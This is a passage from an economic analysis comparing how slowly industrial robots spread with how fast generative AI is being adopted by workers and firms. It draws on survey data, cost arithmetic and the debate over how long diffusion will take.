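| 1975 | ¥11.0 million | ¥2.3 million | 4.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 1978 | ¥11.0 million | ¥3.0 million | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |

The robot's price hardly changed. Payback periods fell by more than two thirds because wages tripled.

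A firm's decision to accept a 3.7-year payback depends on the return it requires. If the 1978 robot lasted 12 years, it would earn about 25% a year in a plant running one shift and over 50% in a plant running two. Mansfield found that Japanese firms often accepted 20%, while American firms often required 30%. A one-shift plant would therefore have bought the robot if it required 20%, but not if it required 30%.

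Suppose that tooling and installation add 50% to the robot's price, which is modest by Schatz's figures. The return on one shift falls to about 15%, too low by either standard, but on two shifts it is still about 35%. Two plants with the same wages, task and information can therefore reach opposite decisions because only one of them runs a second shift.

Labour savings are only part of the benefit of robots. Schatz cites a 1981 survey in which lower labour costs were by far the most common motive for buying robots, and users found it hard to put a value on flexibility or better quality. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation*, better quality is the most common motive for adopting advanced technologies. A firm that leaves hard-to-price benefits out of its payback calculation will reject some robots that would have paid for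 themselves.

Some firms also can't raise the money for a robot that would be profitable. Leigh and colleagues summarise work by Gómez and Vargas, who found that from 1994 to 2002 plants with heavy debts were less likely to adopt robots but no less likely to adopt other, cheaper technologies. Nobody at the Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 workshop thought lack of capital was an important obstacle, but the companies represented there included Ford, General Electric and Westinghouse, which could borrow more easily than a small machine shop.

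### Wages and ageing

If wages matter this much, countries with higher wages should have more robots. Tani tested this on eight countries in 1984 by relating the logarithm of robot density to the logarithm of hourly wages in US dollars. Wages explained only 19% of the variation. When Tani left out the United States, they explained 81%, and a 10% higher wage went with about 57% more robots per worker.

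The United States was the exception because it had the highest wages, at $9.19 an hour, but few robots. The equation fitted to the other seven countries predicts about 165 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees for the United States, which had 7.5. Tani attributed the gap to the unusually strong dollar in 1984, which made American wages look higher than usual relative to foreign ones. At 124 yen to the dollar, close to the 1987 rate, the United States would have fit the equation. This is plausible, since factories had bought their robots over the previous decade and a single year's exchange rate is a poor guide to relative wages over that period. Still, dropping the one country that contradicts a theory is a weak test of it, and with only seven countries left, much of the fit depends on Japan and Sweden.

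Changes within Japan are better evidence, because robot sales took off as wages rose and payback periods shortened. Data on individual firms also offer some support. Acemoglu and colleagues found that US firms using robots and other advanced technologies in 2016–18 had paid higher wages in 2015 than similar firms in the same industry. High wages may have encouraged these firms to automate, but they may also have already automated by 2015 and moved their staff into better-paid jobs.

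An ageing workforce, like high wages, can encourage companies to adopt robots. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that middle-aged workers do much of the manual work in factories, so a country with fewer of them has more reason to buy robots. They found that differences in ageing accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. Germany, Japan and South Korea were all ageing quickly, but they also have large car or electronics industries, which buy robots anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also compared industries and found that ageing had a stronger effect in those that relied more on middle-aged workers, a pattern that is harder to explain by a country's mix of industries.

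### The long life of old equipment

A firm that already owns a machine has paid for it, so it compares the full cost of a new machine with only the running cost of the old one. Suppose a conventional machine tool costs $50,000 a year to run, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $20,000 a year. A numerically controlled (NC) one costs $30,000 a year to run, and its purchase price adds $35,000. A new factory would choose the NC machine because its total cost is $65,000 a year rather than $70,000. A factory that already had the conventional machine would keep it until it wore out, because running it costs only $50,000 a year.

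Durable equipment limits how fast the stock can change. If machines last 20 years and factories replace a twentieth of them every year, converting half the stock takes ten years, even if every new machine is of the new type. Conversion was much slower than that in American metalworking, where only 17.3% of the newest machine tools were numerically controlled (NC) in 1983.

Metcalfe reports that Mansfield tested whether the durability of old equipment slowed adoption and found that it added nothing to his explanation. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because Mansfield was measuring how soon firms first used an innovation, and a factory can add one new machine without scrapping its old ones. Old equipment should matter more for how long a firm takes to switch completely. In Mansfield's study of diesel locomotives, over 70% of 30 randomly chosen American railways took more than eight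 years to do so, and 10% took more than 14. Old steam engines were probably only one reason they took so long. Mansfield also found that firms that started late tended to convert faster, which made up some of the lost time.

Manufacturers replace equipment sooner when their products change. A Japanese car body around 1980 needed 3,000 to 4,000 spot welds, and in the 1960s car makers had bought special machines that made many of them at once. Each machine was set up for one model, so every new model meant an expensive rebuild. As models changed more often, the machines became a worse investment. Car makers replaced them, even though they still worked, with robots that could often be taught the welds for a new model in an hour.

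### The narrow range of tasks

Most early robots repeated fixed movements and could not respond to their surroundings. In the early 1980s, fewer than 5% of American robots had the sensors to do so, according to Schatz. Robots were most useful for making batches of similar parts. A workshop that makes one-off parts would spend too long reprogramming a robot, and a factory that makes millions of identical parts can often do better with a machine built for that job.

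Robots still suit some industries much better than others. Acemoglu and colleagues note that robots can weld, paint and sort but have trouble stitching shoes. In American manufacturing as a whole, 45% of workers are at firms that use robots. The figure is 87% in hardware manufacturing, 82% in forging and 75% in dairy products. Outside manufacturing, few firms use robots.

The Census Bureau asked US firms directly what had limited their use of robots in 2016–18. Firms could choose more than one answer.

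| Answer | Firms without robots | Firms with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing limited adoption | 41% | 64% |
| Not applicable to this business | 50% | 8% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% |
| Technology not mature | 1% | 4% |
| Lacked skilled people | 1% | 4% |
| Lacked capital | 1% | 7% |
| Safety or security concerns | 0% | 3% |
| Laws and regulations | 0% | 2% |

Firms without robots gave "not applicable" as the reason seven times as often as "too expensive". This is the most direct evidence that the range of tasks robots can do sets a low ceiling on adoption, although the sample covers the whole economy, including many firms, such as law offices, that nobody would expect to buy an industrial robot.

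The survey answers probably understate the importance of cost. Firms that had robots were more than twice as likely as those without to call them too expensive, perhaps because they had paid for integration. The 41% that reported no obstacle but had no robot are hard to interpret. Some must have seen no benefit, but others may never have considered robots, an answer the survey didn't offer. The survey therefore can't rule out the epidemic model, in which firms hold back because they lack information.

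### Skills, suppliers and complementary investment

Complementary investment is the spending on training, reorganisation, software and data that a technology needs before it pays off. Aron described a Japanese company that expected its new robots to raise output and pay for themselves within a year. Instead, production fell and total costs rose by 30%. By the end of the second year, costs were 25% lower than with manual production. If those figures applied to each full year, the company would still have been slightly behind after two years and ahead early in the third. A manager who judged the robots after 12 months would have dropped them, and Aron reports that many American managers dropped theirs after similar experiences.

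Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related pattern for whole economies in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose ten people at a 100-person firm spend a year redesigning its work around a new computer system. National statistics count their hours as an input but don't count the new way of working as an output, so measured productivity falls by about 10%. The redesign later helps the firm produce more, and because the statistics never counted it as capital, measured productivity then rises by too much. On a chart, the dip and steep rise look like a J.

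Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that, after adjusting for the hidden investments that accompany computer hardware and software, American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. They infer the size of these investments partly from the stock market, reasoning that investors value a company at more than its buildings and machines because it also owns useful ways of working. If share prices were high for other reasons, such as monopoly profits, the estimate is too large. The J-curve can explain why productivity statistics lag behind investment, but it doesn't show that firms bought computers later than they should have.

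The best evidence that complementary investment caused delays comes from studies of mainframes and large computer users. The slowest organisations had the most software and procedures to rebuild, and the gains from computers grew over five to seven years. The evidence for robots is weaker, because Aron's company is a single case and the well-documented cost of integration already includes much of what a robot buyer has to spend on engineering.

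Firms may also need help from outside. Leigh and colleagues surveyed 428 American factories in 2018 and found that those in regions with many robots and workers skilled in using them were more likely to adopt. A factory in such a region can see robots at work nearby, hire people who know them and get repairs quickly. But only 5.3% of the factories they contacted gave usable answers. Firms interested in robots were probably more likely to reply, since about 27% of those that gave usable answers had robots, far more than in the Census Bureau's surveys. Cause may also run the other way, because technicians move to places where factories already use robots. In the Census Bureau's table, hardly any firms without robots blamed a lack of skilled people. A shortage of skills seems to matter more once a firm has robots and wants to do more with them.

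### Unions, safety rules and policy

Unions have sometimes held a technology back. Mansfield gives the example of the American painters' union, in which some local branches refused to use spray guns. Aron thought Japanese unions had the opposite effect. Large Japanese companies guaranteed jobs until the age of 55 to 60, retrained workers whose jobs went to robots, and paid two bonuses a year that depended on profits. Each company also had a single union for all its workers. The workers therefore had little reason to oppose robots and some reason to want them.

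It is hard to tell how much this mattered. Guaranteed lifetime employment also makes it harder to save money with a robot, because the company has to keep paying the worker. The company saves money only if it has other work for that person, and fast-growing Japanese companies usually did. Growth may therefore explain both the workers' goodwill and the robot purchases.

Safety concerns, too, can either slow adoption or speed it up. Guards and fences add to the cost of a robot cell, but factories often gave robots dangerous work first. When Japan's robot association asked firms why they would install robots in future, worker safety came second, after economic advantage. Arc welders had to wear masks and take frequent breaks because of the heat and fumes, so a robot could save time by working without stopping. Stricter protection for workers makes manual work in such conditions more expensive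 and robots more attractive. In the Census Bureau's survey, very few firms, with or without robots, mentioned safety or regulations as an obstacle.

Governments have mostly tried to speed up adoption. In 1980 a new robot leasing company in Japan got 60% of its operating funds from cheap government-backed loans. The government also budgeted ¥5.8 billion in low-interest loans for smaller manufacturers and let buyers deduct an extra 12.5% of a robot's price from taxable profits in the first year. The extra deduction only postponed tax, which firms usually had to pay back from the sixth year.

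These programmes were small compared with the market. In its first year the leasing company signed 52 contracts worth ¥1.15 billion, or about 1.5% of the ¥78.4 billion of robots that Japan produced in 1980. The loan budget equalled about 7% of that production. The programmes may have helped small firms that could not otherwise have afforded a robot, but they can't have started the boom, because the value of production had already grown by 27% a year from 1970 to 1979, without adjusting for inflation. The US Air Force is more likely to have started a market, because it bought NC machines for its contractors when few manufacturers wanted them.

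### Which causes matter most?

The table ranks the causes by how strong the evidence is that each one affected adoption. A cause with weak evidence may still have had a large effect in some places.

| Cause | Evidence | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low profitability relative to the outlay | Strong: similar results for many technologies and industries | Slow growth, and a low ceiling until costs fall |
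| Narrow range of tasks | Strong: firms' own answers and large gaps between industries | Low ceiling |
| Cost of integration | Fairly strong: cost data and the much higher use in large plants | Low ceiling among small firms |
| Complementary investment | Fairly strong for computers, weaker for robots | Slow growth in depth of use and output |
| Low wages and a young workforce | Moderate: comparisons of countries, industries and firms | Slow growth, and a low ceiling while labour is cheap |
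| Long life of old equipment | Moderate: clear arithmetic, but no effect on first use in Mansfield's tests | Slow growth in depth of use |
| Shortage of skills and suppliers | Weak: small surveys with unclear direction of cause | Slow growth |
| Unions, safety rules and policy | Weak: single cases that point both ways | Faster or slower growth, depending on the case |

Several of these causes are parts of profitability. Wages determine how much a robot saves, integration accounts for much of its cost, and the old machine determines what the firm gives up by waiting. Mansfield's equation fits so well because it combines them in a single payback period, but for the same reason it can't show which of them a firm would need to change.

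The ceilings on adoption can rise. A robot with better sensors can do more tasks, and cheaper integration would make robots profitable in smaller plants. Forecasters who treat today's share of suitable firms as fixed will underestimate the spread of a technology that is improving quickly. But if they ignore the ceiling, they will expect firms to buy machines they have no use for.

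## How fast is generative AI spreading on the same measures?

By the spring of 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, a share that computers took about 15 years to reach. By the autumn, a quarter of US firms used AI, while about 2% use robots. But most workers and firms still use AI for only a small part of what they do. In a large survey from the winter of 2025–26, about nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity.

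### Workers and the public

The best record of individual use comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Since August 2024 they have asked about generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. According to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the survey copies the core questions and timing of the government's Current Population Survey, which produced the figures for computer use at work from 1984 to 2003. This makes the records of AI and computer use easier to compare than most.

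*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that in late 2024, 27% of employed respondents had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 10% had used it every workday. The quarterly figures below count anyone who uses it at all. They come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and a companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

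| Quarter | Workers using generative AI for their job | Adults using it for any purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 33.3% | 44.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 31.0% | 46.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 35.1% | 51.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 40.7% | 55.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% | 61.8% |

Use of generative AI at work grew by 9.5 percentage points a year from the end of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, about four times as fast as computer use at work grew between 1984 and 1993. Overall use of generative AI is 61.8%, the same as the share of American homes that had a computer in 2003, 26 years after the first mass-market PCs.

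Other surveys mostly agree. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026 found that half used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The exception is a survey by Hartley and colleagues, which found that use at work fell, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

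Bick and colleagues compared the spread of generative AI, the PC and the internet, counting from each one's first mass-market product. They concluded that generative AI had spread faster than the PC at work, and faster than both the PC and the internet overall. An earlier draft by Bick, Blandin and Deming had found that generative AI and the PC spread about equally fast at work. Newer data show a clearer gap, with 40.7% of workers using generative AI three years after ChatGPT, compared with 25.1% using a computer three years after the IBM PC of 1981. Counting from the Apple II and its rivals in 1977 makes the PC's spread look even slower.

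The comparison slightly favors AI because both surveys count occasional users. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user, but someone with a computer on their desk in 1984 probably used it for much of the day. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, that only 12% of workers used generative AI daily in November 2025. Daily use had grown by 32% in a year and total use by 31%, so the share of users who used it daily had barely changed.

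### Electricity, computers and AI on one clock

Esposito and Zhang try to get around the problem of choosing a start date by dividing each technology's early history into the same stages.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | – |
| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
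| Internet | – | Commercial opening, 1995 | – |
| AI | AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | GPT-2, an early text model, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product. By that measure, generative AI reached 45% of workers in year seven. The internet had reached 42% by year six in their figures, or 38% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, and computers didn't reach 45% until about year 15. For use at home, AI and the internet were about level at year five. The PC took 22 years to reach the same share, and electricity took 26. Esposito and Zhang call AI's spread at work "fast but not without precedent", citing the internet as the precedent.

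That conclusion depends on counting from the release of GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 as a research model that few people outside the field could use, whereas anyone with the money could buy an Apple II in 1977. Generative AI reached 45% of workers three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while the internet took about six years to reach a similar share. AI is ahead of the PC from either starting point, but it is clearly ahead of the internet only if the count starts with ChatGPT in 2022.

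The early stages are also hard to date. Esposito and Zhang find that the time from breakthrough to usable product was 14 years for electricity and six for both computing and AI. AI's figure falls to two if the breakthrough was the 2017 transformer instead of AlexNet. They also note that 24% of US firms used AI by October 2026, close to the 25% of workers who used a computer in the PC's seventh year. This match means little because it compares a share of firms with a share of workers.

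### Firms

The Census Bureau has asked US firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. The sample is 1.2 million businesses, and a different group of 200,000 gets the questions every two weeks. Allen reports about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, or roughly one in ten of the businesses surveyed.

The figures up to 2025 come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The later ones come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, which tabulates the U.S. Census Bureau's results for all US employers. The bureau's own *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) confirms one of these later figures, 19.8% for the round collected up to 3 May, which asked about the two weeks to 19 April.

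| Two weeks ending | What the question covered | US firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| 16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| 19 April 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | Any business function, with a new name for AI | 24.2% |
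| 1 November 2026 | Any business function, with a new name for AI | 25.0% |

The jump in November 2025 came from a change in the question. The old question was whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, and the new one covers "any of its business functions". A factory that used AI to write advertisements but not to make anything could reasonably have answered no before the change and yes afterward. Allen found that the new wording raised the measured share by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, where writing and analysis are often the product.

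Growth was about 2.7-fold under the old question and 1.4-fold under the new one, which together make a roughly fourfold increase over three years. Joining the two series overstates this as a nearly sevenfold rise, from 3.7% to 24.6%.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces the second change to an executive order on terminology. Since 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this was formerly called AI. It also replaced the old examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with more familiar ones, such as generating marketing material or code. The new name might make some firms answer no, and the new examples might remind others that they should answer yes. The combined effect looks small so far, as the share fell by 0.4 points in the first round and then rose by 0.8,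 and it had moved by more than that between earlier rounds.

Firms have also become better at predicting their own use. In late 2023 they expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed.

Large firms use AI more than small ones, but the gap is much smaller than it is for robots. In Willison's averages of the six rounds up to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 27.9% of those with 50 to 99 and 23.3% of those with one to four. The largest firms were therefore less than twice as likely as the smallest to use it. American factories with 250 or more workers were about nine times as likely to have a robot as those with fewer than 20. A tiny firm can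 buy a single chatbot subscription but has no equivalent way to buy a small part of a robot cell.

The share of large firms using AI is the closest match to Mansfield's robot figures. Mansfield found that half of the major firms in an American industry had a robot about 12 years after the first firm did. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, about 41% of large firms used AI, but the Census question also counts older kinds of AI, which many of these firms had used before ChatGPT.

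### Why other sources give higher figures

Published shares for 2025 and 2026 run from under 20% of firms to nearly 90%.

| Who is in the count | Date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once | December 2025 | Use in a business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same | 32% |
| US workers aged 18 to 64 | November 2025 | Any use of generative AI for the job | 41% |
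| US businesses that use Ramp | September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | 69% |
| US firms, weighted by employees | November 2025 | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | 78% |
| Organisations in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | A respondent reports regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% |

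Ramp sells corporate cards and payment software, and its index measures the share of its customers that paid for an AI product in a given month. That share was 55.9% in September 2026, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), and the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also puts it above half. A payment is stronger evidence than a survey answer, though it doesn't show that anybody used the product. The index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, so it could be too low even for Ramp's own customers. But companies that choose a young financial-software firm are unlikely to be typical. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that the old Census question was too narrow, which the bureau's own revision supports. Even after that revision, Ramp's figure for December 2025 was 46.6%, compared with the bureau's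 18%.

The 69% comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Working with central banks, they surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Their definition of AI includes machine learning for data processing as well as text generation. In the American part of the survey, firms employing 78% of workers used some form of AI, and firms employing 54% used language models.

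Allen attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to weighting. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, so weighting by employees raises the figure sharply, as it did for robots. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own survey answers by employment and gets only 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys, and the other 46 must have other causes.

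One likely cause is that respondents differ in how much use they think is worth reporting. The same working paper found that workers used AI for tasks at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms said the business used it. Some managers evidently know that their staff use chatbots but do not count this as the business using AI. Executives who answer a central bank's survey may count more kinds of use, and Allen suggests that senior leaders may also feel pressure to appear up to date.

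The worker survey supports the same conclusion. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but the firms that the Census Bureau counted as AI users employed only 32% of workers. Even if all of those employees used it, many other users must have worked elsewhere. Some work for the government or for themselves, so they fall outside the bureau's sample, but the rest probably work at firms that said they didn't use AI. The Census figure is best read as the share of firms that have deliberately adopted AI. This distinction hardly exists for robots, because workers don't install them without their managers' knowledge.

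The "nearly 90%" in the table comes from a McKinsey survey. Benaich notes that 36% of the survey's 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so it is a reasonable guide to big companies but not to firms in general.

### Depth of use

Bick and colleagues measured depth as the share of all working hours in which people used generative AI. Respondents reported how many days they had used it and roughly how long on those days, which gives a minimum and a maximum. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* shows the calculation with an early version of the late-2024 data. In that version, 21.8% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and they used it for 6.0% to 24.9% of their hours. Multiplying the share of workers by the share of their hours gives 1.3% to 5.4% of all hours. The published version of the study gives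 a range of 1% to 7%.

Executives spend about as little time using AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds used it in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

Older technologies were also slow to get beyond a few per cent on measures of how heavily they were used. Numerically controlled (NC) machines were 4.7% of the machine tools in American metalworking in 1983, 28 years after they first went on sale. Generative AI reached a similar range, a few per cent of hours, two years after ChatGPT. The units are different, because an NC machine could run all day and an "assisted" hour may contain only one or two questions, so this is at most a hint that AI's depth of use is also growing quickly.

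Use is also spread thinly across jobs. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. The share of individual job tasks for which at least half of the people who do them use AI is less than 3%.

Firms show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. Sales and marketing was the most common function, followed by strategy and IT. Two thirds used AI only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. Tabarrok, using the same survey, reports that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business to use AI.

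All of these figures on firms date from the winter of 2025–26. The share of firms using AI has since risen by about two fifths, and depth has probably risen too. According to Poleg's *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It*, the hours that AI assisted and the hours it saved were both still rising slowly in Bick and colleagues' survey in the second quarter of 2026. Assisted hours rose much faster in some groups. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* shows the assisted share in science occupations rising from 3.9% to 10.1% of hours in a year, but it had been 12.7% a quarter earlier, so the series for such a small group is noisy.

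### Agents and automated use

The main questions asked by the Census Bureau and by Bick and colleagues don't separate AI agents from chatbots. Hours of use are also a poor measure of agents. A programmer might spend five minutes giving an agent a job that takes it three hours, and would report five minutes of use.

AI companies' own records give a partial view. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified chatbot conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, from August 2025, along with requests made through the application programming interface (API), which lets a company's software call the model without anyone typing. Automation, where the user hands over a task for the model to complete, made up 77% of business use through the API and about half of chatbot use.

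Chatbot users also delegated more. The share of conversations in which someone gave Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Appel and colleagues had changed the model that classified the conversations, which could have created a false trend. They repeated the analysis with the older model and still found a significant rise.

These are shares of one company's traffic, so they don't show how many firms automate work or how much they automate. They are also more than a year old, which is a long time in the development of AI agents. Census Bureau data suggest that heavy automation was still rare last winter. Tabarrok reports that at about a tenth of the firms using AI, it had performed a task that an employee used to do. Of those firms, 7.1% said AI had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4% two years earlier, and 22% said a moderate number,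 up from 13%. This means AI had taken over a moderate or large number of tasks at roughly one US firm in 200, a very small but fast-growing share.

### Effect on output

Most firms report that AI has had no effect on their productivity or employment so far. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee, the study's measure of productivity. More than 90% reported no effect on employment. Firms gave the Census Bureau similar answers about the last six months. 2.3% said AI had increased their total employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Those shares had hardly changed in two years.

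In late 2024, workers reported that generative AI saved them 1.4% of all working hours, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. If they put all of that time into equally productive work, output would rise by about 1.4%, which a manager could easily miss among ordinary changes in sales. Poleg points out that the savings are also hard to judge from memory, since people may overlook small ones or credit AI for time they would have saved anyway.

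The McKinsey survey is more positive. Benaich reports that 37% of its respondents credited AI with some improvement in their organisation's earnings, though "some" includes even small gains. McKinsey's survey also took place about six months later and covered much larger organisations. Neither survey measured what would have happened without AI.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI more widely also performed better commercially. This may be because stronger firms adopt more technology, as stronger Spanish manufacturers did with robots, so the finding doesn't measure AI's effect on a firm.

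The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to have more effect over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, which is still less than one percentage point a year. American employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

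### Differences between countries

In the European Union, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in a three-month period in 2025, according to official figures in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026). Reported use was much higher in the United States, where 52% to 56% of adults surveyed from the spring to the end of that year said they had used it, though the survey excluded people over 64 and counted use at any time. Use also varied widely within Europe, from 17.2% in Turkey and 17.8% in Romania to 46.6% in Estonia among the 16 countries Watanabe studied.

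For each of the 16 countries, Watanabe found the year when internet use was about as common as generative AI use was in 2025. In Greece, for example, 44% of people used generative AI in 2025, the same share that used the internet in 2010. The matching years fell between 2003 and 2010, eight to 15 years after the internet opened to commercial use. Generative AI reached the same levels within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Most of these countries adopted the internet late, however. Watanabe had to leave out Germany, France, Sweden and others because internet use there was already higher than 2025 AI use when the data began, so AI's lead over the internet would be smaller in those countries.

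Generative AI has also spread more evenly between social groups than the internet did. In the typical country, the gap in use between people with high and low education was 29 percentage points, compared with 56 points for the internet at the same stage. Part of this narrowing may come from teenagers, who use AI a lot and count as having little education because they are still at school. When Watanabe accounted for changes in education levels, the gap still narrowed, but by only 10 or 11 points in the seven or eight countries with enough data.

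Countries worldwide differ much more in depth of use. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and South Korea 3.7, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age person in Israel therefore used Claude about 35 times as much as one in Nigeria. Use rose strongly with national income, though Claude is only one product and people in poorer countries may prefer free or local rivals.

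People in more than 150 countries were using Claude by August 2025, so the adoption lag between rich and poor countries is now very short, at least for chatbots. However, these countries differ greatly in how much they use them. Comin and Mestieri found the same combination of short lags and large differences in use for older technologies, although China was also decades behind Japan in adopting industrial robots.

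## Do the causes of slow robot adoption apply to AI?

Some of the causes of slow robot adoption also apply to AI. The price of equipment and the long life of old machines hold back AI much less than they held back robots. Reorganising work around AI seems about as hard as it was for robots, and legal rules are a bigger obstacle for AI. The main dispute is over whether AI agents will soon do much of the reorganising.

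### The case for decades and the case against it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They write that "diffusion occurs over decades, not years." People and organisations can change only so fast, they argue, and this limits every technology that requires them to change. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

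The argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own obstacles, and a better model mainly speeds up the first. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's confidence in their view.

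Critics reply that AI, unlike earlier machines, can do the work of its own adoption. The blogger Alexander (2026) writes in *My AI Opinions* that "AI can orchestrate its own diffusion." A company that bought PCs needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and it might not have wanted to hire all those people. Alexander expects that a sufficiently capable AI could connect itself to the company's systems and even plan the staff training. If Alexander is right, robots, machine tools and computers are all a poor reference class, because people had to do the work of adopting them, such as designing the cells that robots work in.

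The two sides disagree less about dates than they do in their slogans. Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" that starts when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. He reached the ten-year figure by starting from about 20 years for the PC and shortening it because AI has spread faster so far, so he too is forecasting from a past technology. He also gives even odds that AI will be capable of 90% of those jobs by 2034. Adding the two medians, which gives only a rough estimate, suggests that AI will do half of those jobs by the mid-2040s, about two decades after ChatGPT's release.

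### Price and outlay

The price of robot arms fell by roughly 6% a year between 1995 and the late 2010s. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI gets as much cheaper in seven months as robot arms did in about two decades. In one of Epoch's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

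We can use Mansfield's equation to estimate how much this should matter. The steel innovation in the earlier example took about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If its outlay fell to zero and nothing else changed, it would still take about eight years. If the payback period also halved, it would take less than three. These are extrapolations from 12 old innovations, but they suggest that cheap AI will spread much faster only if it shortens the payback period on the whole project, including training and reorganisation.

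Model fees may be a small part of that project's cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm spends $10,000 on model fees and $90,000 on connecting the model to its records, training staff and checking results. A 13-fold fall in fees cuts the total by only 9%. Robot buyers had the same experience when arms became cheap but integration stayed expensive. Epoch's estimate also holds performance constant, so a firm's bill may rise if it always buys the newest model or replaces a chatbot with an agent that works for hours.

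Falling prices should raise the maximum level of adoption more for AI than for robots. Tasks that were not worth automating at 30 cents each may be worth automating at a fraction of a cent, even where wages are low. Low wages should therefore delay AI less than they delayed robots, although people in richer countries still use Anthropic's Claude far more than people in poorer ones.

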